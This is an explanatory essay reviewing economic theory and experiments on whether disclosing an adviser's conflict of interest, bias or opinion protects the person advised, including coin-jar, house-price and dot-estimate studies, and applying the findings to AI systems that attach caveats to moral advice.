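# Whether disclosing an adviser's own view or bias protects the person advised

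## What is an adviser's disclosure meant to do?

In research on advice, disclosure means telling people something about their adviser that may have influenced the advice, such as a commission, a known leaning, a personal opinion, or the fact that the adviser is a machine. Financial regulators require it, and medical societies and universities ask for it, on much the same reasoning that people who know about a bias can allow for it. Psychologists and economists have tested that reasoning on human advisers for about two decades and found less support for it than its popularity would suggest. The same question now arises for AI systems, which give advice on a very large scale and often attach a caveat to it.

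Suppose a woman with a comfortable salary asks an AI system how much of it she should give to charity. The AI suggests about ten per cent and adds that this is only an opinion, on which thoughtful people disagree. In this literature, the AI is called the adviser and the woman the advisee. The caveat is true, and it may lead her to give the figure less weight or look up an opposing argument. She may also conclude that ten per cent must be the sensible answer, because the AI was candid enough to admit its limits.

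One person's charity budget is a small matter, but many people now consult the same few systems. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, a study of religious belief and moral advice-seeking, cites a count of 900 million weekly users for OpenAI's ChatGPT early that year. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a random sample of 1 million conversations with its model, Claude. In roughly 6% of them, people wanted guidance on what to do next, such as whether to take a job or move halfway across the world. When people take such questions to thousands of different friends, priests and aunts, the advisers' slants differ and partly cancel. If the slants are independent and of typical size s, the average slant across n advisers is only about s/√n, so the average across 10,000 advisers is about a hundredth of one adviser's slant. When everyone asks one system,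 the average slant stays the same however many people ask.

### What an adviser can disclose

Some disclosures do more than others to help the advisee work out which way the advice leans, and by how much.

The classic disclosure is of a conflict of interest, which *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) defines as a clash between someone's professional responsibilities and their personal interests. These interests are often material but may also involve power or status. A broker who admits to owning the shares she recommends tells her client which way her advice is likely to be slanted, but not by how much. With AI systems, the interest usually belongs to the company behind the product. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi and Davodi, 2026) gives the examples of recommender systems that optimise for engagement and sales assistants that optimise for purchases.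 Some disclosures of interest don't even reveal the direction of the slant. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, reproduces a notice from the brokerage Charles Schwab warning that the firm, its staff, its consultants or their clients may hold, buy or sell the securities it discusses.

A bias is a systematic pull in the advice, whatever its cause and whether or not anyone profits from it. Disclosure of a bias can in principle be exact, as when the owner of a kitchen scale warns that it reads fifty grams heavy, but advisers seldom know their own leanings that well. Disclosing a view gives different information. When the woman who asked about charity hears "this is only my opinion", she learns where the figure came from and how much authority to give it, but not whether ten per cent is too high or too low.

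An identity label, which discloses only that the adviser or the text is AI, doesn't show the direction or size of any bias. Someone who distrusts machines will mark down good and bad advice alike, and experiments with AI labels test how far people do so. An intent disclosure is much more informative because it states what the adviser is trying to achieve. Cain describes an experiment on general-knowledge questions in which some students read that their suggested answers came from a person trying to make them answer too high, so they could tell which way to correct. Other students could not, because they read a vaguer notice, modelled on industry boilerplate, that the person may have wanted to push them "one way or another".

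### Why it ought to work

Loewenstein and colleagues argue that disclosure would probably be an effective remedy for conflicts of interest if advisers and advisees were perfectly rational and well informed. Advisees would discount the advice to correct for the bias they expected in it. Advisers who wanted people to value their advice would foresee this and avoid such conflicts.

What disclosure can do depends largely on whether anyone can check the advice itself. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, contrast a restaurant's calorie count, which a laboratory can test, with a doctor's opinion that a patient is ideally suited to a clinical trial, when the doctor earns a fee for the referral. When facts can be checked, a buyer who assumes the worst about anything a seller leaves out can in theory force the seller to reveal everything. Requiring the doctor to give more information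 would be useless, since nobody could tell whether it was true, but a regulator can still require advisers to disclose their interest in the advice, such as the referral fee. Moral advice, like the doctor's opinion, can't be checked in this way.

The standard theory of advice that nobody can check comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser knows something that an advisee does not and sends her a message, and she then takes an action that affects them both. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides (Wolitzky, 2024), works through the simplest version. The adviser knows a number θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The advisee picks an action a and loses (θ − a)², so she wants a to equal θ. The adviser loses (θ + b − a)², and so wants a to equal θ + b, which is too high for her by b. Both of them know b. Economists call this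 setting "cheap talk" because sending a message does not itself change either party's loss or commit either of them to anything.

Exact honesty cannot last in this game. If the advisee took every number at face value, the adviser would add b to it. If she then subtracted b, he would add 2b, and so on without end. Vaguer advice can last, with the adviser saying only which of several ranges θ falls in and the advisee picking the middle of that range. For this to be stable, an adviser whose θ is exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between naming the range below and the range above, which makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. The upper ranges have to be wide so that an adviser who named the next one up would overshoot even the answer he wants.

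Since the ranges must add up to 1, there can be N of them only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With b = 1/20, there can be three: 0 to 2/15, 2/15 to 7/15, and 7/15 to 1. The advisee's expected squared error is then about 0.016, against 0.083 if she had no advice and guessed one half, so an adviser with a known slant has removed about four-fifths of her error. Once b reaches 1/4, only one range is left and the advice carries no information. Sobel and Crawford prove more generally that the advisee does better the closer the two parties' preferences are, if they settle on the most informative arrangement open to them.

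The advisee in this model is not misled on average, because she knows the bias and allows for it fully, but the conflict makes the advice she receives less precise. This is the ideal behind disclosure, and it is demanding for both adviser and advisee. Hasani Balyani and colleagues turned the game into an honesty test for language models, with values of b that permit at most 7, 4, 3 and 2 ranges. Even after a hint giving the right number of ranges, models that reason before answering named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, and models that do not did so in at most 0.5%. An advisee who discounted such an adviser's messages as the theory prescribes would often be correcting for a strategy the adviser was not using.

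As Cain points out, the 1982 model describes a conflict that is already fully disclosed and does not compare it with one the advisee does not know about. Li and Madarasz made that comparison in *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (2008) and found many cases in which both parties do better when the expert need not reveal the bias. An advisee who cannot tell a strongly biased expert from a mildly biased one believes the strongly biased one more than she would if she knew his bias, and this lets him communicate more precisely.

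*Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) reaches a similar result for an expert who stays silent, perhaps because he knows nothing. An advisee who knows he is biased toward higher choices will suspect him of hiding a low value, and will choose too low. If she had not known the direction of his bias, she would have stayed nearer the average, which is the right choice if he really was ignorant. This harm arises when the expert's bias is small. Neither result depends on anyone making a mistake, so disclosure can fail even among perfectly rational people.

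### Three conditions and a formula

According to Cain, disclosure protects the advisee only if three conditions hold. She must be able to estimate whether, and how much, the disclosed problem has influenced the adviser. She must be able to correct for that influence. And the disclosure must have no bad effects of its own that she leaves uncorrected. Cain thinks these conditions often go unmet. To make the estimate alone, she needs to know how seriously the adviser takes professional norms and how tempting the incentive is. Most people also think of a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, but the research Cain reviews finds that the bias is more often unconscious. An advisee who is satisfied that her adviser is not corrupt may therefore see nothing to correct.

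The third condition concerns how disclosure affects the adviser as well as the advisee. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) builds a conceptual model around this condition, in which disclosure can lead advisers to give more biased advice and backfires when advisees do not discount the advice enough to make up the difference.

Some arithmetic makes this exact. Let the thing in question have a true value, and let the advice exceed it by b on average. Advisees knock off d on average, so their final judgements are out by b − d, with some scatter around that average. Call the variance of the scatter v. The expected squared error is then

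(b − d)² + v

because the scatter averages to zero and the cross term drops out. Disclosure is meant to raise d until it meets b. It can also change b, if the adviser exaggerates to offset the expected discount or feels freer to mislead someone who has had a warning. An adviser afraid of looking greedy might equally rein the advice in. And it can change v. Cain gives two reasons to expect more scatter: advisees who distrust the advice fall back on their own information, which may be poor, and they disagree with one another about how selfish advisers are.

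Take an antique clock worth $100 and a dealer who earns a commission on the price. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | b | d | Average final judgement | v | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 10 | 4 | $106 | 9 | 45 |
| Disclosure, dealer's advice unchanged | 10 | 9 | $101 | 25 | 26 |
| Disclosure, dealer exaggerates | 18 | 9 | $109 | 25 | 106 |
| Disclosure, dealer gives the true price | 0 | 9 | $91 | 25 | 106 |

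In the second row, disclosure works as its defenders hope. Buyers' guesses vary more than before, but they are so much closer to the true value on average that the error falls from 45 to 26. In the third row, buyers make the same deduction, more than twice what they took off without the warning, but they end up worse off than if they had not been warned, because the dealer has raised the valuation by another $8. They would have to deduct about $13.50 to be as well off as before. The coin-jar study in Cain's dissertation was designed to test whether real advisers respond like this.

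In the last row, the dealer has the same commission and makes the same disclosure but quotes the true price. Buyers discount the quote and end up as far below the true price as the exaggerating dealer led them above it. A blanket warning that reveals an interest but not the size of its effect therefore harms the honest adviser's clients too.

### When there is no true value

Everything in the table depends on the clock being worth $100. Even where a true value exists, the conclusion can depend on whether it is used as the benchmark. People in the coin-jar study tended to guess low, so advisers with a stake in high guesses sometimes pushed them towards the true value. An undisclosed conflict seemed to do no harm when guesses were compared with the real contents of the jars, but it seemed harmful when they were compared with the private estimates of advisers who had no such stake.

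Nobody can measure the right share of a salary to give away. Someone who thinks the well-off owe strangers nearly everything they can spare will find the AI's ten per cent far too low, and someone who thinks charity is purely optional will find it too high. So b is negative on the first view and positive on the second. If the caveat leads the woman to settle on six per cent instead of ten, whether it has brought her closer to the right share depends on which view of ethics is correct.

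The missing value has substitutes, but all are incomplete. One is what the adviser would have said without the interest. If a fundraiser on commission recommends fifteen per cent, and would have recommended ten on a flat wage, the commission adds five points of bias, whatever the right answer is. An AI model tuned to keep people talking could likewise be compared with the same model before tuning. Such comparisons don't apply to a sincere view with no interest behind it. Another substitute is the answer the woman would have given without advice, but that counts every influence on her as an error, including a good argument she had not thought of.

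An experimenter can measure steering, which is how far people's judgements move towards a position after they read it, without settling any moral question. If judgements move less with the caveat than without it, the caveat has reduced steering. Calling that protection also requires judging that people should have resisted the view, and the honest dealer's customers show that they should not always do so.

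The variance, v, also means something different for moral questions. Variance in estimates of a clock's price is error, because the clock has one value, but variance in what people think they owe to strangers is moral disagreement, and a society may have good reason to keep some of it. An AI that led millions of people to the same answer of ten per cent would reduce v almost to nothing, which is an improvement by the formula. A caveat on a single answer doesn't address this worry about shared advisers. Developers' published rules on when a model should offer an opinion at all are more directly relevant.

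## Do advisers give more biased advice after disclosing?

In the example of the antique clock, disclosure backfired because the dealer raised his valuation once his customers knew about his commission. Cain, with George Loewenstein and Don Moore, tested whether people do this in an experiment with jars of coins, published in 2005, and found that they do. Later experiments have found the same among advisers who could not avoid a conflict of interest and lost nothing by giving bad advice. When advisers could avoid the conflict, or could expect to suffer for misleading someone, disclosure often left advice no worse and sometimes improved it a great deal.

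### Six jars of coins

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, 67 as advisers and 80 as advisees. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of coins up close, knowing it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and handed one to each advisee, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then estimated its value. Advisees earned up to $5 for accuracy.

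With aligned pay, an adviser earned more when the advisee's estimate was accurate, and the advisee knew this. With a conflict of interest, the adviser earned more the further the estimate rose above the jar's true value, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 too high. Some advisees weren't told about the conflict, while others read about it in large bold type directly beneath the adviser's suggestion. Every adviser also recorded a private estimate of each jar and earned a bonus if it was close, so the researchers could compare what advisers recommended with what they believed.

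The jars held $18.16 on average. The bias, b, is the average suggestion minus that amount, and the discount, d, is the average suggestion minus the average estimate.

| | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Bias in the advice, b | −$1.68 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Discount, d | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |
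| Average error left, b − d | −$3.95 | −$1.35 | −$0.02 |
| Standard deviation of estimates | $2.20 | $3.56 | $5.00 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The conflict alone raised the average suggestion by $3.68, and disclosing it raised the average by another $4, a statistically significant increase. Disclosure also more than doubled the amount by which suggestions exceeded the advisers' own private estimates, from $3.32 to $7.10. Cain excluded two suggestions, one cent and $4,000, both from the same adviser with a disclosed conflict.

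On average, the advisees seem to have coped perfectly. They took $6.02 off advice that was $6.00 too high, and their mean estimate was two cents from the truth. Yet the average size of their errors, ignoring direction, rose from $5.14 to $6.69. An average can be right when nobody's estimate is: an advisee who says $13 and another who says $23 average out at $18, and each is about $5 out. In the formula (b − d)² + v, the extra scatter more than cancels the better average. The sum is 1.35² + 3.56², or about 14.5, for the hidden conflict and 0.02² + 5.00², or about 25, for the disclosed one. (The standard deviations compare advisees' averages over all six jars, so these sums understate the error on any single jar.)

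The near-perfect average was also partly luck, because inflated advice offset the students' tendency to guess low. Advisers with aligned pay privately valued the jars at about $15.70, and their advisees guessed even lower, at $14.21.

To get round this, Cain calculated a "virtual error", which replaces each jar's real contents with the average private estimate of these advisers, who had studied the jars closely and knew the range. Against this benchmark, the average size of advisees' errors was $3.41 with aligned pay, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one. Disclosure made advisees significantly less accurate by either measure. But the students' pay depended on the jars' real contents, and advisees earned $1.25 a round with disclosure and $1.59 without. The gap just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at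 least this large about one time in twenty).

The experiment gives good evidence that disclosure made advisers inflate more and advisees less accurate, but the evidence for the steps in between is weaker. The higher average estimate under disclosure (p = 0.19), the wider spread (p = 0.39) and the larger discount (p = 0.11) could each be chance, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from higher estimates and how much from scatter. Experience did not help. Everyone learned the true values during the last three rounds, and advisees earned slightly less in those rounds than before, though the difference was not significant.

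### Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing

One of Cain's two explanations for the advisers' behaviour is strategic exaggeration, in which the adviser expects the advisee to discount his advice after the disclosure and inflates it to compensate. In the coin-jar study, the adviser's pay reached its maximum once the advisee's estimate was $5 too high. To get that estimate, he had to suggest the jar's value plus $5, plus whatever he expected the advisee to subtract. If he thought a warning would make the advisee subtract $3 more, he had to raise his suggestion by $3.

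Loewenstein and colleagues concede that strategic exaggeration may not make much logical sense for an adviser with no scruples. If a higher figure pays better, he should have given the highest one he could before anybody warned the advisee. Exaggerating more after disclosure therefore makes sense only for an adviser who is aiming at a particular result, as the cap on pay encouraged, or who was already holding back for fear of looking absurd.

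The other explanation is moral licensing. The adviser wants the money but also feels some duty to the advisee, so he limits how far he misleads her. Once she has been warned, he feels that she can look after herself, and he allows himself to mislead her more. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, compare this to bluffing at poker, which is acceptable because all the players know that bluffing is part of the game.

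Psychologists first used the idea of licensing for a slightly different effect. In experiments by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, people who had just had a chance to show that they were not prejudiced became more willing to act on a stereotype. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of the broader research on moral licensing, found that the size of the effect depends on whether other people are watching. An adviser who discloses might also feel licensed because he has already done the honest thing, but he can feel licensed simply because he thinks the advisee should now expect bias.

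The two explanations predict the same result in the coin-jar study, so Cain and colleagues tested them separately in their 2011 paper. In the study on strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, as predicted. A smaller group toned their advice down because they expected an advisee who knew about the conflict to dismiss anything obviously inflated. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strategic restraint. In the coin-jar study, too, advisers' suggestions varied far more when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden (a standard deviation of $8.40 against $4.81), although the average went up.

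The study on moral licensing gave clearer support. Participants rated how unethical it would be for an adviser to deliberately mislead someone, for instance by quoting a number of jelly beans he knew was outside the possible range. They judged it less unethical if a disclosure came first. But people may find an act more excusable without becoming more likely to do it.

Neither mechanism always operates. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, Ismayilov and Potters measured both by asking advisers how they expected advisees to react and how acceptable they found deception. The advisers did not expect disclosure to change advisees' reactions much, and they found deception no more acceptable with disclosure than without it. Deceptive advice and mistrust were also equally common in both cases. Cain's account would predict this for advisers who feel no licence and foresee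 no extra discount, so the result is stronger evidence against assuming that the two mechanisms apply to advisers in general than against the account itself.

Whether advisers exaggerate more after disclosing also depends on the kind of advice they give. In experiments described in *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), advisers recommended one of two dice, each with its own prizes, and earned a reward only if the advisee picked the worse one. About 85% recommended the worse die whether or not they had to disclose the reward. An adviser who already recommends the worse of two options can't exaggerate further, as he could when estimating the price of a jar or a house.

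Both explanations depend on human motives, such as guilt and the wish for a larger payment, so we would need separate evidence to know whether AI models do anything comparable.

### House prices and a replication

One objection to using coin jars is that advisees knew so little about them that they had no other basis for an estimate when they distrusted the advice, and discounting it often made their estimates less accurate. The main experiment in the 2011 paper therefore used houses. Its 261 participants, from the Carnegie Mellon community, estimated the sale prices of four homes near the campus in Pittsburgh that had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Everyone got a photograph, a map and details such as the number of bedrooms, but only advisers saw the homes' tax valuations and the prices of comparable houses. Each advisee kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so that the adviser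 could gain or lose the advisee's trust. Advisers who had to disclose copied out the disclosure by hand.

Advisers with aligned pay suggested about $204,000 whether or not they disclosed how they were paid, some $14,000 above the true average price of the houses. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,138 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed. The advisers' private estimates were between $200,000 and $204,000 in every condition. The conflicted advisers were therefore knowingly recommending prices above their own estimates, by about $31,000 when the conflict was hidden and about $52,000 when it was disclosed.

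This time the advisees discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, by about $26,000 against $11,000 without one, but the advisers had raised their advice by even more. The average estimate was $229,605 with disclosure and $221,209 without it, while the houses had sold for an average of about $190,400. In the coin-jar study, disclosure brought the average estimate closer to the truth but increased the scatter. With the houses, it made both worse. In thousands of dollars, the average error rose from about 31 to 39 and the standard deviation from 33 to 44, which raises the expected squared error from roughly 2,000 to 3,400.

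Neither increase was significant by itself (p = 0.23 for the estimates and 0.31 for the spread), but together they cut advisees' earnings per house from $1.37 to $0.87, a significant drop. Advisers earned slightly more, $2.98 with disclosure and $2.67 without, though this difference could be due to chance.

In 2019, Sunita Sah of Cornell University published the only direct replication on record of Cain and colleagues' house-price experiment. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict of interest. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure led advisees to make higher or less accurate estimates, or to discount the advice more. But when she pooled her results with the original ones, advisees were financially worse off with disclosure.

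The effect on advisers is therefore better established than its consequences for advisees, partly because estimates vary so much from person to person that a rise of a few thousand dollars is hard to detect. Separate evidence addresses why advisees do not discount advice enough to protect themselves.

The private estimates also limit how far the result extends. Cain believes that most real conflicts bias people without their noticing, but these advisers knew they were exaggerating. In the coin-jar study, advisers with a conflict privately valued the jars at about $1.20 more than other advisers did, a faint hint of self-deception, but the difference was not significant and there was no similar difference for the houses. A doctor who sincerely believes in the drug she has links to is not deliberately exaggerating, so disclosure may affect her quite differently.

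Cain himself warns against concluding that disclosure generally does harm, because two experiments are not a fair sample of all disclosures. He expects it to help experienced people who often take advice, such as institutional investors, because they can learn how much to discount it. Home buyers and patients are much less likely to have that experience.

### When advisers can refuse the conflict

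In the coin and house experiments, the researchers assigned advisers a conflict of interest that they could not refuse. But some real conflicts can be refused, as when a doctor declines a drug company's dinner. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers have that choice. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots, some filled in and some clear, and learned the exact number of filled dots. Advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if their estimate was within ten of the right number.

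In the first of three experiments, the 97 advisers had no choice of pay scheme. They all earned $5 if their advisee's estimate was too high and $10 if it was too high by 100 or more. Disclosure backfired, as it had with the coins and houses. Advice averaged 29 dots too high when the pay scheme was secret and 92 too high when advisees knew about it. Advisees trusted the advice less after disclosure, but their estimates averaged 100 dots too high, compared with 14 without it. The share of estimates within ten dots of the answer fell from 27.5% to 13%, though the difference fell short of statistical significance.

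In the second experiment, with 101 new pairs, advisers could choose to earn $5 if the advisee's estimate was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When their choice would stay secret, 63% chose the conflicted pay, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. Average advice was 62 dots too high with secrecy and 8 with disclosure, and the share of advisees who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%.

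Advisers who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, against $3.33 for those who accepted it. Of those who refused, 74% gave an ethical reason, so they were not simply betting that honest advice would pay better. Those who accepted the conflict gave advice that was no more biased with disclosure than without. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing works on people who can tell themselves they were honest about a situation they couldn't avoid, and that this is harder when they chose the conflict.

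In the last experiment, 248 university alumni acted as advisers. A new condition let advisers choose whether to disclose, and advisees learned if their adviser had chosen not to.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who took the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Their average overstatement, in dots | 144 | 146 | 136 |
| Average overstatement by all advisers | 57 | 23 | 32 |
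| Advisees within ten dots of the answer | 30% | 51% | 52% |

Advisers who refused the conflict of interest were almost exactly accurate, so the average overstatement is close to the share who accepted it multiplied by how much they exaggerated. Disclosure reduced that share but left the exaggeration about the same. Advisees with a conflicted adviser were no safer when the adviser had to disclose, but far fewer advisees had such an adviser.

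Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as mandatory disclosure because silence looked bad. In the voluntary condition, all 65 advisers who refused the conflict disclosed that they had, most of them to show that they were trustworthy. Of the 20 who accepted it, 11 disclosed it, and two of those explained that advisees would have guessed anyway. This matches the theoretical argument that a well-informed party who says nothing reveals that he has something to hide, but it relied on advisees knowing that the adviser had chosen silence. Outside the laboratory, people often don't notice that choice. Sah and Loewenstein mention that films released without advance screenings for critics earn more than films with bad reviews because some people don't wonder why there are no reviews.

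The evidence for this kind of deterrence in real markets is mixed. Sah and Loewenstein point to the District of Columbia, where drug companies' spending on marketing to doctors fell between 2007 and 2010 under a rule requiring them to disclose it, although it is unclear whether the doctors or the companies pulled back. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, cite research finding that after the US government began publishing drug companies' payments to doctors, the average payment hardly changed, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors. Cain also found reasons to expect advisers to rearrange their affairs to avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure, even when doing so costs them something.

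### Fines, ratings and professional norms

A second group of experiments still gave advisers a conflict of interest they could not avoid, but changed what could happen to them afterwards. Church and Kuang thought that financial advisers face two pressures missing from the coin-jar study, because investors can refuse to invest and can complain. They paired 202 students as advisers and investors. Only the adviser knew that an asset's value lay between 26 and 50, so the unbiased advice was the midpoint, 38. He earned a fixed fee plus 40% of the value the investor predicted, provided that she put some money in. She doubled her investment if her prediction was within 10 of the true value, which was 32, and lost half of it otherwise.

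Some investors could also commit in advance to punishing bad advice. If an investor who did so lost money, she paid 10 points, and the adviser lost 25 points if his advice had been more than 10 away from the true value. She got nothing back, so a purely self-interested investor would never have chosen to commit.

| | Advisers' average bias | Investors' average error |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no fines | 20 | 22 |
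| No disclosure, fines possible | 20 | 23 |
| Disclosure, no fines | 15 | 22 |
| Disclosure, fines possible | 10 | 14 |

Only the combination of disclosure and fines made a significant difference. Fines alone had no significant effect, presumably because investors who don't know about a conflict have little reason to suspect the adviser. Disclosure alone did not worsen the advice, as it had with the coins, and Church and Kuang attribute this to the investors' freedom not to invest. An adviser earned no bonus if nobody invested. When there were no fines, 22% of the investors who knew about the conflict kept their money instead of investing it, and none of the others did.

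The threat of a fine worked even though only 15% of the investors with both protections chose to punish. The fine was 25 points, more than the 23 points an adviser gained by persuading an investor to predict 100 instead of 42, the highest advice that would escape a fine. Investors did better almost entirely because the advice was better. They discounted it only slightly in every condition and, if anything, least where they did best.

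Reputation is a milder sanction, and experiments on its effect have produced conflicting results. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the coin-jar result in the laboratory, then found that it shrank or even reversed as people gained experience and advisers built reputations. They also found that reputations sometimes formed more easily without disclosure.

Deck and Tracy found a similar benefit from secrecy and none from disclosure. Their 72 participants played 29 rounds in which advisees chose between two jars of coins using an adviser's valuations. Advisees picked an adviser after seeing his average star rating, and rated him from one to five stars after learning what their chosen jar held. An adviser earned 75 cents each time an advisee picked him and another 50 cents if she then chose jar A. When advisees did not know about the 50 cents, Deck and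 Tracy saw little sign that advisers overvalued jar A. When advisees did know, advisers overvalued it, and advisees could not fully allow for this.

So concern for their reputation was keeping these advisers honest before disclosure, and disclosure weakened that effect. This fits moral licensing rather well. Strategic exaggeration alone explains it less easily, since an adviser whose income depends mainly on his ratings takes a risk by exaggerating to someone who is now watching for it.

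How people see an adviser's job may matter as much as what they can do to him. In a series of studies with real money at stake, Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could make advice more or less biased. When ordinary participants played financial advisers, a role in which they considered self-interest normal, disclosure tended to increase the bias. When they played medical advisers, whom they expected to put patients first, disclosure tended to reduce it. Among working professionals in both fields, disclosure typically reduced the bias. Sah's explanation is that having to disclose a conflict reminds advisers of whatever norm they associate with their role.

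That would make the student volunteers in most of these experiments a poor guide to how professionals behave, because students who act as advisers for half an hour have no clients to answer to and no professional code to remember.

### Whether anyone can catch the adviser

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the favourable experiments make dishonesty unrealistically easy to see. Koch and Schmidt gave their advisers a very narrow range for the true value, and many recommended figures outside it. When advisees later learned the range, they could tell that those advisers had lied, and a disclosed conflict explained why. Church and Kuang acknowledge that their fines fell automatically on anyone who gave bad advice. In some of Sah's studies, the medical advisers knew that the option they earned money on was clearly worse for the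 patient, while the financial advisers could tell themselves that it might be better, so it is unclear whether medical norms or the lack of an excuse explains the difference between the two groups. Cain and Banker accept that when Sah removed the excuse from both settings, disclosure reduced bias among people who had medical norms in mind, but they count this only as evidence about deliberate lying.

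They say the coin-jar advisers had "plausible deniability", because nobody could prove that an adviser who valued a jar at $24 did not believe it. They argue that real professionals are usually in the same position. Doctors with links to opioid manufacturers could reasonably have thought the drugs were right for their patients' pain, and many analysts who rated Enron a "strong buy" shortly before it collapsed plausibly meant it. If they are right, the experiments in which disclosure improved advice are unrepresentative of most professional advice.

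Deniability explains the disagreement about reputation. Deck and Tracy used coin jars so that an adviser could always claim to have meant what he said, whereas Koch and Schmidt's advisees could identify a lie. Deniability also explains why four rounds with the same adviser, and feedback on the true prices, did not help people estimate house prices. They could see that the advice had been too high, but an honest adviser could easily overvalue a house.

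But it can't be the whole explanation. In Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment, advisers knew that exactly 409 dots were filled, and their advisees knew they had this information. Any figure well above 409 was therefore a deliberate lie, yet disclosure made the lies larger. The advisers were anonymous, met their advisee only once and faced no penalty. Knowing that they are lying does not seem to be enough to restrain advisers, and disclosure improves advice when it puts them at risk of losing a fee, being fined, or damaging their reputation or self-image.

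Cain and Banker's objection applies least to the evidence on avoidable conflicts. It is hard to establish whether a particular valuation was honest, but there is a record of whether an adviser took the commission. Sah and Loewenstein's advisees did not need to detect any lies to benefit, because the improvement came earlier, when advisers decided how to be paid.

Bias is especially easy to deny in moral advice because nobody can check whether the advice is right. For the same reason, nobody can fine advisers for bad answers, and ratings will reward advice that people like. But anyone can check whether an adviser earns a commission from the charity he recommends, and he can give up that commission.

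## Why do people warned of a bias still follow the advice?

In the house-price experiment, advisees who knew that their adviser profited from high estimates took only about $26,000 off valuations that were about $65,000 too high. One reason is that people find it hard to disregard a figure once they have seen it, even when they distrust its source. A disclosure made face to face can also make advice more awkward to refuse, and one that people barely notice can make the adviser seem more knowledgeable. Some advisees make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because the adviser had something to gain.

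### Anchoring

When people estimate something they don't know, their answers drift towards whatever number they have just been thinking about, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain describes a demonstration by Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their telephone number and treated the result as a year. They said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that year, then guessed the actual year, which was 451. Their guesses followed their telephone numbers, although people know that telephone numbers have nothing to do with Attila.

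Numbers from people with an obvious motive influence us in the same way. In a mock trial that Cain also describes, the plaintiff's side suggested damages of $15 million to $50 million to some jurors and $50 million to $150 million to others. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, although the judge had told the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. Jurors seem to have been sceptical enough to choose the bottom of the range, but the plaintiff had still set that range. Experts are affected too. When researchers changed the listing price of a property, professional estate agents changed their valuations in the same direction.

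In the experiment on general-knowledge questions mentioned earlier, Cain and Don Moore tested whether a plain warning about the source would help. They offered 112 students a better chance of winning $100 for more accurate answers to questions such as the population of the United States. Before answering, each student saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low (422 million or 141 million, when the true figure was 281 million) and said whether the real figure was above or below it. Each student also read one of four notices, which said that the suggestions came from someone trying to make them answer too high, someone trying to make them answer too low, a random process, or someone who may have been pushing them one way or the other.

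Students who saw high suggestions gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations higher than students who saw low ones. The notices made no significant difference. Students who took the first notice seriously should have lowered their answers, whichever suggestions they saw, but those who read it did not detectably do so.

The result is striking, but the experiment had only about 14 students in each of its eight groups (two kinds of suggestion by four notices), so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the warnings. Cain lists it as an "unwritten experiment", and it has had much less scrutiny than the coin-jar study. The house-price advisees did discount their adviser's figures more after a disclosure, so warnings about money can have some effect. It is safer to conclude that a warning leaves much of the anchor's influence in place.

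Most anchoring research concerns numbers, but beliefs can be just as hard to undo. Cain cites experiments in which people changed their minds because of some evidence, learned that it was worthless, and did not return to their original beliefs. A caveat after an opinion could fail for the same reason. By the time the woman who asked about charity reads that ten per cent is only an opinion, she already has the figure in mind, and perhaps some reasons for it.

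People also tend to be less suspicious of their own adviser than of others. In one survey, many patients accepted that gifts from drug companies might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine the gifts influencing their own doctor. A patient who thinks this way can understand a disclosure and still see no reason to discount the doctor's advice.

Anchoring and misplaced loyalty explain why people discount biased advice too little. But an adviser's number anchors people whether or not the adviser discloses a bias, so anchoring can't explain why disclosure would make them more likely to follow the advice.

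### The burden of disclosure

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, showed that people can follow advice even after being warned of the adviser's bias. They recruited 240 members of the public at a research truck in Pittsburgh, half as advisers and half as advisees. Each advisee chose between two lotteries, A and B, with prizes decided by the roll of a die. Lottery A included a $20 Amazon voucher, while nothing in lottery B was worth much more than $5. In a pilot survey, 98% of people preferred A.

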